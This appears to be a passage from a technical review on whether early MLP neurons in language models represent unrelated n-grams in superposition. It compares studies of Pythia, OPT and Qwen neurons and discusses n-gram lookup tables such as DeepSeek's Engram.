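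Early layers may instead contain many neurons that each compute an AND of tokens, which requires a negative bias even if the neuron detects only one phrase. Interference in the residual stream could make that bias more negative. When a dedicated neuron's inputs are noisy, a more negative bias prevents false alarms, but the neuron then needs larger weights for the true signal. Gurnee and colleagues think superposition in the stream may accompany superposition among neurons, but the first can occur without the second.

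The scale of the weights also depends on the normalization step before the MLP, which multiplies each component by a learned factor. Halving all these factors and doubling the input weights would leave the neurons' activations unchanged but would double the product of weight length and bias that the researchers measured.

Comparing neurons within one layer would avoid differences in scale between layers. If sharing causes the pattern, neurons that respond to a larger number of unrelated n-grams should have longer weight vectors, as in the six-neuron code.

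### A network that only seemed to use superposition

The predecessor of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network shows how convincing evidence of superposition can have another explanation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced this earlier network to test a method for splitting a network's weights into understandable parts. The network had to output $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 rarely active inputs, using only 50 neurons. It stored the inputs along fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The stream carried $x$ to the output, and the neurons had to supply the ReLU.

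The obvious solution without superposition is to compute the ReLU for 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. An active input is equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1, so ignoring it costs an average squared error of

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \text{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.167$$

Half of the inputs have this error and half have none, so the average is 0.083. The trained network did better. It also treated all 100 inputs about equally and spread each over several neurons, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. The researchers who built it had some doubts that this was superposition, because its solutions seemed to depend less on how rarely the inputs were active than they expected.

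Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different source for the advantage. The 100 random directions are not exactly perpendicular. Two of them typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, so the residual stream returns each input mixed with small amounts of the others. To produce the right output, the neurons must correct this as well, so their actual task is

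$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the corrections. The network could reduce its total error by fitting part of $M$, without computing more than 50 ReLUs.

To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on the combined task so they could vary $M$. With $M$ set to zero, the network no longer beat the 0.083 baseline on sparse inputs. When $M$ was a random matrix, the network's advantage over the baseline grew as the typical entry of $M$ rose to about 0.03, then shrank. A network trained with $M$ and then switched to the clean task returned to the baseline immediately, so $M$ had not just helped training find a better way to compute the ReLUs. The neurons read and wrote mostly along the 50 or so strongest directions of $M$.

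The explanation is incomplete. A network Shi and colleagues built from $M$ alone beat the baseline but did not match the trained network. They also note that the curves come from single training runs and have no error bars. Still, the advantage disappeared when they removed $M$, which is strong evidence that it depended on $M$.

The clean version of the task also weakens the counting argument for language models. The task had twice as many sparse features as neurons, but the network left out half of the features when trained with squared error, and shared neurons between features only when trained with a different loss. So even if text contains many more useful n-grams than a layer has neurons, a language model may not need to put them in superposition, because it can leave out the less useful ones. The task doesn't show whether language models leave n-grams out or superpose them, because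 they are trained with a third kind of loss.

Pythia has no matrix $M$ to remove, but the topic of the passage is also an unintended signal in the compound-word data. Researchers could remove it by keeping the first 22 tokens of each passage and changing only the last two, so that the same text ends once in "social security" and once in each near miss. A neuron that still distinguishes the endings must be responding to the words themselves.

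## Are early neurons really mixtures of unrelated n-grams?

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the first few layers of Pythia that fire for many unrelated phrases. Several later studies, mostly of newer models, conclude that a typical neuron has one clear function. Both findings could be right, since early layers may differ from later ones, and the newer studies often exclude weak activations, which many unrelated phrases may cause.

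### Neurons for single words

Some of the best evidence for dedicated neurons comes from early layers. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so the researchers could count any activation above zero as firing, however weak.

They searched the first half of each network for neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron qualified if it fired at least 95 percent of the time that a token appeared, and if five or fewer such tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons qualified. Most of them detect variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Each layer covers mostly different tokens from the layers below it. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers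 cover more than 10,000.

More than 80 percent of these neurons add a vector that points away from the token they detect. This could be one way early layers erase token identity, an effect Feucht and colleagues observed with linear probes.

A neuron for the single token "school" doesn't combine tokens, but Voita and colleagues report similar results for bigrams and trigrams. Larger models have more neurons specialized for these n-grams, and each layer mostly covers n-grams that earlier layers don't.

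The first half of OPT 66B has about 1.2 million neurons (32 layers of 36,864 each), so the 5,351 token detectors make up fewer than one in 200. A looser count, of neurons that fire almost entirely on one to five tokens, gives a much larger share in the largest models. But this count includes neurons regardless of which tokens came before the ones they fire on. A neuron that fired only on "factors" after "prime" and on "Coven" after "International" would look highly specialized because it fires on just two tokens, even though it mixes two unrelated bigrams.

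### Why would a model leave neurons unused?

In some layers of OPT 66B, more than 70 percent of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Voita and colleagues found these "dead" neurons only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. If early layers share neurons among n-grams because they have too few neurons, it is strange that so many go unused.

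Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have few concepts to represent relative to their number of neurons. The number of simple token patterns is limited, so a large model can give some of them their own neurons. Later layers deal with finer distinctions of meaning, which are too numerous to have their own neurons.

Some of the silent neurons may detect phrases too rare to appear in the sample. A phrase that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about an 82 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 20 million, but would have occurred about 1,800 times in OPT's 180 billion training tokens. The researchers point out that this would be further evidence for dedicated neurons. A neuron that responded to hundreds of common n-grams would have activated somewhere in the sample.

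Other neurons may have died by accident during training. A ReLU neuron whose input is negative on every example receives no gradient, so training can't revive it. The model could therefore have many dead neurons and still be short of working ones. The family's 350-million-parameter model has no dead neurons. Unlike the others, it applies normalization after each attention and MLP layer instead of before, which suggests that the number of dead neurons depends on the architecture as well as on how many n-grams there are to represent. Pythia's GELU neurons still receive a small gradient when their input is moderately negative, so they may die less often.

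Dead neurons also make superposition harder to define. If 70 percent of a layer's 36,864 neurons are dead, about 11,000 are in use. If the layer represented 20,000 n-grams, the working neurons would have to share them, even though the layer has more than 20,000 neurons in total.

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLPs. One reason is that the stream needs compression much more, because every layer has to share its limited dimensions. In OPT 66B, it has 9,216 dimensions, a quarter of the number of neurons in a single layer. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. A method for splitting a model's weights into separate components also found fewer active components in the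 MLPs than there are neurons.

The argument that sharing neurons would cause interference is weakest for bigrams, because only one bigram can end at each position. The argument that models have enough neurons not to need sharing is stronger, and the dead neurons in OPT support it. But spare neurons do not prevent sharing. The small network that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained had twice as many neurons as pairs to detect, and it still used overlapping sets of neurons for those pairs.

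### Related offshoots

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic examples of neurons that mix unrelated things. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Its main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

A neuron in this model can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, so the audits count each sign, called a pole, separately. Roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7 percent have two related functions. Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

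The essay attributes most apparent mixtures to these offshoots. One neuron detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated. Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalization.

A Chinese news article on the essay, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes an experiment in which Cammarata reduced one layer of an image model from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model from scratch. The ten neurons became broader rather than becoming arbitrary mixtures. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

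It is doubtful whether this result carries over to n-grams. Curves at ten angles all belong to an obvious category, and a network can use the information that an image contains some kind of curve. "Prime factors" and "International Covenant" share no such category, and different words follow them. Image features such as curves are also common, and toy models tend to leave out features that are often active rather than superpose them.

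Neuron 111 in the smallest Pythia model might also have grown by offshoots. Its phrases include "prime factors", "International Coven" and German words beginning with "Schönhe". No chain between them is obvious, but the chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" wouldn't be obvious either without "diy". However, a determined reader can find a chain between almost any two phrases, so finding one would be weak evidence that the neuron grew this way.

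The neuron's training history would be better evidence. Pythia includes snapshots of each model from throughout training, so researchers could record which phrases activated neuron 111 at each stage. New phrases should resemble earlier ones more than chance would predict if the neuron added them as offshoots, but not if the model put unrelated phrases on the same neuron because they rarely interfere.

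The surrounding text could also connect phrases that look unrelated. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identified neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to properties of the text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The phrases that activate such a neuron most strongly could look random even though the texts they come from share a property.

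Even knowing how every offshoot arose would not settle whether there is superposition. If later layers treat "diy" and "iy" differently, the model has two features to represent, and a neuron that fires for both can't distinguish them on its own. The offshoot account explains why these features share a neuron, but not whether the model has more features than neurons.

The 90 percent figure is also weak evidence about the first few layers, because it covers the whole model. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of equal width, so the 2 to 4 percent of poles that Cammarata does not understand would fill one to three layers. In principle, nearly all of them could be in the layers that join tokens.

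Cammarata says the percentages depend heavily on how one chooses to treat weak activations. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. At lower activations, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. In these examples, weak activations broaden a theme instead of adding unrelated ones. In Pythia, by contrast, phrases unrelated to "social security" sometimes activated its neurons more strongly than "social security" did, so ignoring weak activations would not remove the mixture.

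### What a gated neuron can do

Some of the difference between Qwen and Pythia may come from the neurons themselves. Each neuron in Qwen3 has two sets of input weights, and its activation is a product:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_g \cdot x)\,(w_u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the rescaled vector from the residual stream, $w_g$ and $w_u$ are the two sets of weights, and the SiLU is a smooth variant of the ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is open, the activation has the same sign as the second factor.

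Counting poles separately can therefore hide superposition. A neuron that represents two unrelated features, one on each pole, counts as two clean poles. Such a neuron encodes $f_1 - f_2$, which Shi and colleagues use as their smallest example of superposition. A layer of these neurons could be perfectly clean by Cammarata's measure and still represent twice as many features as it has neurons.

The gate also removes a limit on single neurons. As the identity for sums implies, a Pythia neuron that detects both "social security" and "prime factors" generally fires for at least one of their hybrids too. The two inputs of a gated neuron are subject to the same identity, but they can fail on different hybrids:

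| Text ends in | Gate input | Second input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| "prime factors" | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| "social factors" | 3 | −1 | −2.86 |
| "prime security" | −1 | 3 | −0.81 |

In both input columns, the values for the real phrases add up to 2, and so do those for the hybrids, as the identity requires. But only the real phrases produce a positive activation, so one gated neuron can detect two unrelated bigrams on its positive pole without responding there to their hybrids. The hybrids produce negative activations, and the one for "social factors" is larger in magnitude than those for the real phrases.

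These weights are invented, and nobody has shown that trained models use them. But they show that a layer of gated neurons may represent n-grams differently from a layer in Pythia, so finding clean neurons in Qwen would not prove the Pythia findings wrong.

### Strong activations and rare phrases

Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., November 2026) reports more detailed measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of this model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in these experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

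They then asked how many roles each neuron has. For a given activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones it affected, then grouped these small circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. Some are truly polysemantic, such as a neuron for "Colorado" that has a rare mode for "tornado", a word with the same ending.

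Grouping n-grams by circuit is a better test for mixing than reading lists of phrases. If a neuron detected both "prime factors" and "credit card", different tokens would activate it and different later neurons would presumably use the result, so the phrases should fall into separate modes. A neuron that detected hundreds of unrelated n-grams should have many modes. Most neurons in this model have one, which is evidence against widespread mixing. But that result covers all layers together, and neurons in a few early layers could still have many modes.

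The pruning result is weaker evidence, because a small rise in average loss can hide a large effect on rare phrases. Suppose that compound words and names made up 1 percent of tokens, and that pruning doubled the loss on the token after each of them. If the loss on those following tokens was average before pruning, the overall loss would rise by 1 percent, less than the observed 2.9 percent.

The pruning rule also compares neurons with one another on the same token, so it can keep a neuron's moderate response to "social security" if other neurons respond less. It therefore measures how many neurons a token requires, and it would not detect a neuron that it keeps for many unrelated phrases.

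Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence at activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A neuron could still respond to many unrelated n-grams within that range, because each n-gram is so rare. In 100,000 tokens, a neuron's top 3 percent of activations covers 3,000 positions. If a typical phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens, the neuron could respond strongly to a different phrase at each of those positions.

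In another test, research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model used it to predict the neuron's behavior. The model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Simulated activations undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions also helped produce texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

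Predicting a neuron's activations is a much stricter test than finding a plausible label, but the comparison with random text is the easy part. If the test passages came mainly from the neuron's strongest activations, "German words beginning with Schönhe" would score well for neuron 111 despite missing "prime factors". An incomplete description is less likely to pass the simulation if the passages cover the neuron's full range of strong activations.

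testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such results depend on which texts the researchers used, and asks for tests on unusual inputs such as gibberish and novel patterns. For n-grams, gibberish would be especially useful. Random words strung together contain many hybrids such as "prime security", which ordinary text almost never does. A neuron that detects unrelated bigrams in Pythia should often misfire on them, while one dedicated to a single phrase should not.

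### One concept at a time

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. This does not rule out a neuron that detects 500 unrelated bigrams, since such a neuron would respond to only one at a time.

However, the finding concerns what neurons add to the residual stream, which complicates the comparison. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. Neuron 1 in the six-neuron code, for example, helps detect ten bigrams. If its vector combines the directions for all ten, it adds a little of each whenever it fires. For "social security", one contribution is correct and the other nine are interference, which the other neurons help outweigh. Someone who could recognize all ten directions would find ten unrelated concepts in a single activation.

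Whether a test detects this depends on how it interprets the vector. Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, which shows, for example, that one neuron adds "John". A late neuron that prepares the next word is easy to describe this way. An early neuron may instead help later layers detect that a phrase has just ended, and its vector need not resemble any word. The low rate of double concepts is therefore good evidence about neurons whose output corresponds to words, but weaker evidence about neurons that join tokens.

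They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Repeating this for the compound-word neurons in the first few layers would help show whether tools that work in later layers can be trusted in these early ones.

### How many neurons does a token need?

Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured whether it gave "have" or "has" the higher probability. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and replaced all other activations with averages. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce its behavior almost perfectly. A circuit built from the MLP layers' outputs, which mix the neurons together, needed about 100 times as many components.

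The activations were ranked by effect instead of size, so a weak activation could count if its effect was large. But the task compares nearly identical sentences, such as one with "parents" and one with "parent". Replacing a neuron's activation with its average removes only what varies between examples. Processing that all the examples need can remain in those averages, so the neurons that joined tokens may not be among the 200.

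Researchers could apply the method to compounds by pairing "social security" with "national security", choosing a next word that is much more likely after one than the other, and tracing the neurons responsible for the difference. They could then test which other phrases depend on the same neurons.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, examines how sparsity changes with model size across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measures how many neurons must remain active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent, the figure from Goodfire's experiment.

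In all four families of ordinary models, without experts, the required share of neurons fell with size. In Google's Gemma 3 models it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons per token rose in every family:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
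| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase comes from depth, since these figures are totals across all layers. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number per layer rises roughly sixfold, from about 780 to about 4,600.

The study also questions how typical Goodfire's model is. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, but it left intact a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18 percent of active neurons. Inneratom-ai found that 12 percent is enough when all of them are ranked together. Expert neurons also look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard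 clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead, though this may not hold for Goodfire's model.

Neither result directly shows whether neurons mix unrelated features, because a sparse layer can still be in superposition. For example, the layer shared between Python and romance novels uses only one neuron for each feature.

If the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5 percent of its neurons on the average token, then the average neuron is needed on 21.5 percent of tokens, because both percentages count the same neuron-token pairs. A neuron dedicated to one compound word would be needed on perhaps one token in 100,000. The average neuron must therefore respond either to something much broader than an n-gram or to a very large number of n-grams.

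The average covers all layers, and OPT's early neurons fire far less often than its later ones. If Gemma's do too, its early layers would have more room for dedicated neurons than the average suggests. Counting the neurons needed per token in each layer would show how much more. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90 percent figure by labeling neurons. Sampling neurons from the first few layers, and including phrases that activate them well below their maximum, would test the figure where the Pythia studies found mixtures.

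## What changes when a model is given common n-grams in a lookup table?

If early layers use part of their capacity to join tokens, a model that can look up common phrases should need less capacity for that work. Several newer architectures can test this because they store vectors for n-grams in a table. The best-studied table is Engram, developed at DeepSeek. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Engram and compares a model that uses it with an ordinary model of equal size.

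### How Engram works

Engram first merges vocabulary entries that differ only in details like capitalization or a leading space, which shrinks a 128,000-token vocabulary by 23 percent. At each position, it then looks up the last two tokens and the last three.

A table with a row for every possible pair or triple would be far too large, so a hash function turns each n-gram into a row number in a smaller table. Different n-grams can land on the same row. To limit the confusion, Engram uses eight tables for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own hash function $\varphi$, and places the 16 retrieved vectors end to end:

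$$e_t = \big[\,E_{2,1}[\varphi_{2,1}(x_{t-1},x_t)],\ \dots,\ E_{3,8}[\varphi_{3,8}(x_{t-2},x_{t-1},x_t)]\,\big]$$

This vector depends only on the tokens, so it is the same for every Michael Jordan. A gate $\alpha_t$ then compares it with the residual stream $h_t$, which already contains some context, and controls how much of it enters the stream:

$$\alpha_t = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h_t)\cdot \text{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha_t W_V e_t$$

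The stream has $d$ = 2,560 dimensions. Apart from learned scale factors, the input to the sigmoid is $\sqrt{d}$, or about 51, times the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A similarity of 0.1 therefore opens the gate to 99 percent, and −0.1 closes it almost completely. The full design also has a short convolution over neighboring positions, which makes little difference, and four parallel residual streams, each with its own gate.

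The lookup identifies an n-gram in one step, whereas attention and MLP layers otherwise need two. "Social security" and "social factors" map to different rows in the table, so no neuron has to compute "social" AND "security".

But the table also uses a shared code. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables, where each hash function maps an n-gram to one of about 16 million rows. If the model's merged vocabulary has about 99,000 entries, as Engram's does, roughly 600 possible bigrams share each row. Two given bigrams will almost never share all eight rows, so the combination of rows identifies the bigram, much as a set of three neurons did in the six-neuron code.

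### A comparison at equal size

Cheng and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Both have 26.7 billion parameters and use 3.8 billion of them for each token. One of the models, Engram, has 55 routed experts per layer instead of 72 to make room for 5.7 billion parameters of lookup tables. The tables feed into layers 2 and 15 of its 30 layers.

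| Test | Without tables | With tables |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 19.2% | 19.4% |

The lookup table raised the reasoning score more than the trivia score, although one might expect a store of phrases to help most with trivia. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to early layers no longer having to rebuild fixed phrases, which leaves more of the network's depth for other work.

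The tables also seem to free attention for distant text. Among models with equal loss before long-context training, the Engram model retrieved several facts from a long text with 97.0 percent accuracy, compared with 84.2 percent for the ordinary model. This may be because some heads no longer have to fetch the previous token, though we can't tell from these scores which heads changed.

Giving the tables a larger share of the parameters helps only up to a point. In smaller models, the team gave the tables different shares of the parameters that a token doesn't use, and gave the rest to experts. The models did best when the tables got 20 to 25 percent. At about 60 percent, they did no better than a model without tables.

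### Do the early layers have less to do?

Cheng and colleagues use an example from the original Patchscopes study to illustrate the computation they hope a lookup table will save. Patchscopes uses a model to interpret its own vectors. The vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" yielded descriptions of Wales in layers 1 to 3, of the title in layers 4 and 5, and of Diana herself only in layer 6.

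The first test of whether Engram shortens this process applied the model's final output weights to the residual stream after every layer, then compared the resulting provisional predictions with the final one. The provisional predictions were closer to the final ones in the Engram models, especially in early layers. This is weak evidence about joining, because a table can also supply the next word directly. For example, an entry for "Alexander the" could suggest "Great" even if the early layers still did just as much work to join the tokens.

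The second analysis is more relevant because it uses the vectors at the last tokens of names. It relies on centered kernel alignment, which scores two layers as similar if they treat the same pairs of names as alike. For each Engram layer $j$, the team found the five most similar layers of the ordinary model and averaged their numbers, weighted by the similarity $S_{i,j}$:

$$a_j = \frac{\sum_i S_{i,j}\, i}{\sum_i S_{i,j}}$$

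Layer 5 of the Engram model corresponded to about layer 12 of the ordinary one. Averaging over five layers raises the result for the first layer or two, which have few or no layers before them, but it can't explain a seven-layer shift at layer 5. The Engram model therefore seems to form its representations of names in much earlier layers. The analysis doesn't show what the early MLP neurons do instead.

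The table's best position is also consistent with the table replacing joining, which Busigin and Pinter located mainly in early layers. In a 12-layer model, a single table worked best at layer 2, where it lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770. Layer 1 was worse, perhaps because the gate had no context to use before the first attention layer, and the benefit shrank as the table was moved deeper. However, any useful information helps more if it arrives early, because more layers can then use it.

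When the team switched off the trained model's tables, it kept 29 to 44 percent of its performance on factual tests but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. The tables evidently hold much of what the model needs to recall facts, as well as the identity of phrases. They resemble the "multi-token embedding" that Google DeepMind's team proposed as a way to think about early MLP layers. But this model had the tables throughout training, so the drop is weak evidence of where an ordinary model stores the same facts.

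The gates also open at the ends of phrases such as "the Milky Way" and "Princess of Wales". These examples are selective, because each token has eight gates and the published pictures show the ones that best match such patterns.

### When a table adds little

*Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models that learned to close the gates on their n-gram tables, so that removing the tables barely affected performance. The report mainly attributes this to convolutions in the first two layers, which had already combined up to four neighboring tokens before the first table was applied at layer 2. If so, the tables were useless because the tokens had already been joined, which supports the view that such tables replace joining. The report also cites noise from the lookups, so the case is not a clean test of that view.

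A table might also help just by giving the network another gated pathway. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) found that this was largely the case for image generators, where the table's learned contents contributed little. Language models seem to differ. In *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026), a version that looked up only single tokens had the same kind of pathway but barely helped, so the full version's gains came from longer n-grams.

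### How many n-grams are worth storing?

Two earlier designs put the n-gram vectors at the input, before the first layer. *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (Yu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives each of the most frequent n-grams its own vector. A second transformer learns to produce these vectors during training, and the finished model retrieves them from storage. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds vectors for the last two tokens and the last three tokens, looked up by hash, to the ordinary embedding.

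| Design | What it stores | Main cost | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Up to 1 billion n-grams of two to five tokens | 7.7 terabytes of disk; a second model during training | A 1-billion-parameter model matches one with 1.9 billion |
| Huang and colleagues | 12.8 million hashed rows | 13 billion table parameters for a 1.3-billion-parameter model; training 5 to 8 percent slower | A 400-million-parameter model matches one with 1 billion |
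| Cheng and colleagues | Hashed pairs and triples, 5.7 billion parameters | Fewer experts | Better results at equal size |

The first two comparisons match the models' performance but not their total number of parameters, so they are weaker evidence than Engram's that a table is a better use of capacity. They are more informative about how many n-grams are useful. In Yu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, adding 10 million n-grams lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 16.08 to 15.13. A billion n-grams lowered it to 14.58, although the rarest occurred only about 70 times in the training text. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, each fourfold increase in the number of table rows, from 20,000 to 12.8 million, reduced the loss by about 0.015.

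This supports one premise of the argument for superposition, that text contains far more useful n-grams than a layer has neurons. It also suggests that ordinary models represent many of those n-grams badly or not at all, since a table shouldn't help the model much if it already represented them well.

The gain can depend as much on what each vector encodes about its phrase as on how many phrases have vectors. With 10 million n-grams, tripling the size of Yu and colleagues' second transformer lowered perplexity from 15.46 to 15.13. Keeping the smaller transformer and storing a hundred times as many n-grams lowered it only to 15.19.

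Huang and colleagues also ran a test that shows how much depends on which phrases share a row. They number the bigram with previous token $p$ and current token $c$ as $c + pV$, where $V$ = 50,280 is the size of the vocabulary, and use the remainder after dividing by the number of rows. With exactly $64V$ rows, the remainder is

$$c + V\,(p \bmod 64)$$

In the first table, each row identifies the current token exactly but narrows the previous token only to one of 64 groups, so all bigrams that share a row end in the same token. The second table has almost the same number of rows, 3.2 million, but bigrams that end in the same token always get different rows. About 800 possible bigrams share each row in both tables, but the loss fell from 2.714 to 2.702 with the first table and to 2.678 with the second.

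The difference arises because the ordinary embedding already identifies the current token, so later layers can tell apart two bigrams that share a row only if they end in different tokens. Most of the benefit therefore depends on information about the previous token, and sharing a row does little harm when other information resolves the ambiguity. The same principle would let n-grams share neurons, though the rows here belong to a designed table and are not neurons.

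### Adding the words a model already joins

Adding words to a model's vocabulary is a simpler way to avoid having to join their tokens. This matters most for languages whose words tokenizers split into many pieces. Qwen3's tokenizer, for example, needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia as for English to encode the same content. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used detokenization to choose the new vocabulary entries and set their starting vectors.

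Mehta's team built on the method of Kaplan and colleagues, which adds a word if the model can write it out from one of its internal vectors. They found that models also form parts of words before they form the whole word. When "Layla" was split into "L", "ay" and "la", the model formed "Lay" at the second token in the first layer and the whole name at the last token in the fifth. The team's method, FragMend, adds these parts too, which yields two to three times as many new entries from the same text.

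In five languages whose words are split into many tokens, choosing new entries by detokenization gave a better balance of accuracy and token count than choosing the most frequent sequences. This held even when the new entries' vectors started as averages of their pieces' vectors. Starting from the model's internal vectors instead raised scores by about 20 points in several languages with non-Latin scripts. Averages worked best for languages in the Latin alphabet, and the internal vectors did poorly for languages the model doesn't officially support.

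When several words contained the same part, taking the vector from the earliest layer that could produce it usually worked better than averaging all the candidates. In one configuration, this raised reading comprehension in Gujarati from 50.1 to 55.0 percent. Early vectors may contain less information about the surrounding word, which would make them more suitable as general entries.

The results show that a model's internal units are useful enough to serve as real vocabulary entries. They could also help estimate how many n-grams a model represents, which the argument for superposition still lacks. But a model may be able to output a multi-token unit without having combined its tokens into a single internal representation.

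### Did the table replace shared neurons?

Engram is good evidence that early layers do work to join tokens, and that a lookup table can replace this work. It can't show that the work involved superposition, because a table could also replace the work of a layer that had a separate neuron for each phrase. No published study appears to have counted how many unrelated n-grams each neuron helps represent with and without a table.

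*STEM* (2026) reports the closest measurement. It replaces part of each MLP's input computation with a vector looked up from the current token. Most pairs of these vectors are close to perpendicular, which should reduce interference between stored items. But each vector represents a single token, and the angles between them don't measure how many phrases a neuron responds to.

A direct test would repeat the compound-word probes on four small models, trained on the same data and identical except for their tables:

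| Table | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | Separate tokens, which it has to join |
| Rows chosen by the current token | An additional pathway, but no joined tokens |
| Rows chosen by the n-gram, with random vectors that never change | Joined tokens, but no stored knowledge about them |
| Rows chosen by the n-gram, with trained vectors | Joined tokens and stored knowledge |

Giving each n-gram a random vector is enough to join its tokens, because the random vectors for "social security" and "social factors" are nearly perpendicular. These vectors would act like the hashing stage that Google DeepMind's team looked for in the early layers of Pythia.

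Probe scores alone would not be enough, since any neuron after the table could read "social security" directly from the residual stream. Researchers would also need to measure each neuron's non-linear excess, to see whether it still computes an AND, and record which unrelated phrases activate it in ordinary text.

If joining tokens causes the mixtures, neurons in the last two models should compute fewer ANDs and respond to fewer unrelated phrases. But the freed neurons might represent other features and remain just as mixed. That result would be consistent with a general shortage of neurons, though mixtures can also arise by chance.

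Yu and colleagues' design allows a test that takes less compute and needs only one model. Their table of 10 million n-grams includes only those that occur at least about 22,000 times in the training text. Phrases just below this cutoff are almost as common as those just above it, but they reach the first layer as separate tokens instead of having their own vectors. If early neurons each help to join the tokens of many different phrases, phrases below the cutoff should depend on overlapping groups of neurons much more than phrases above it.
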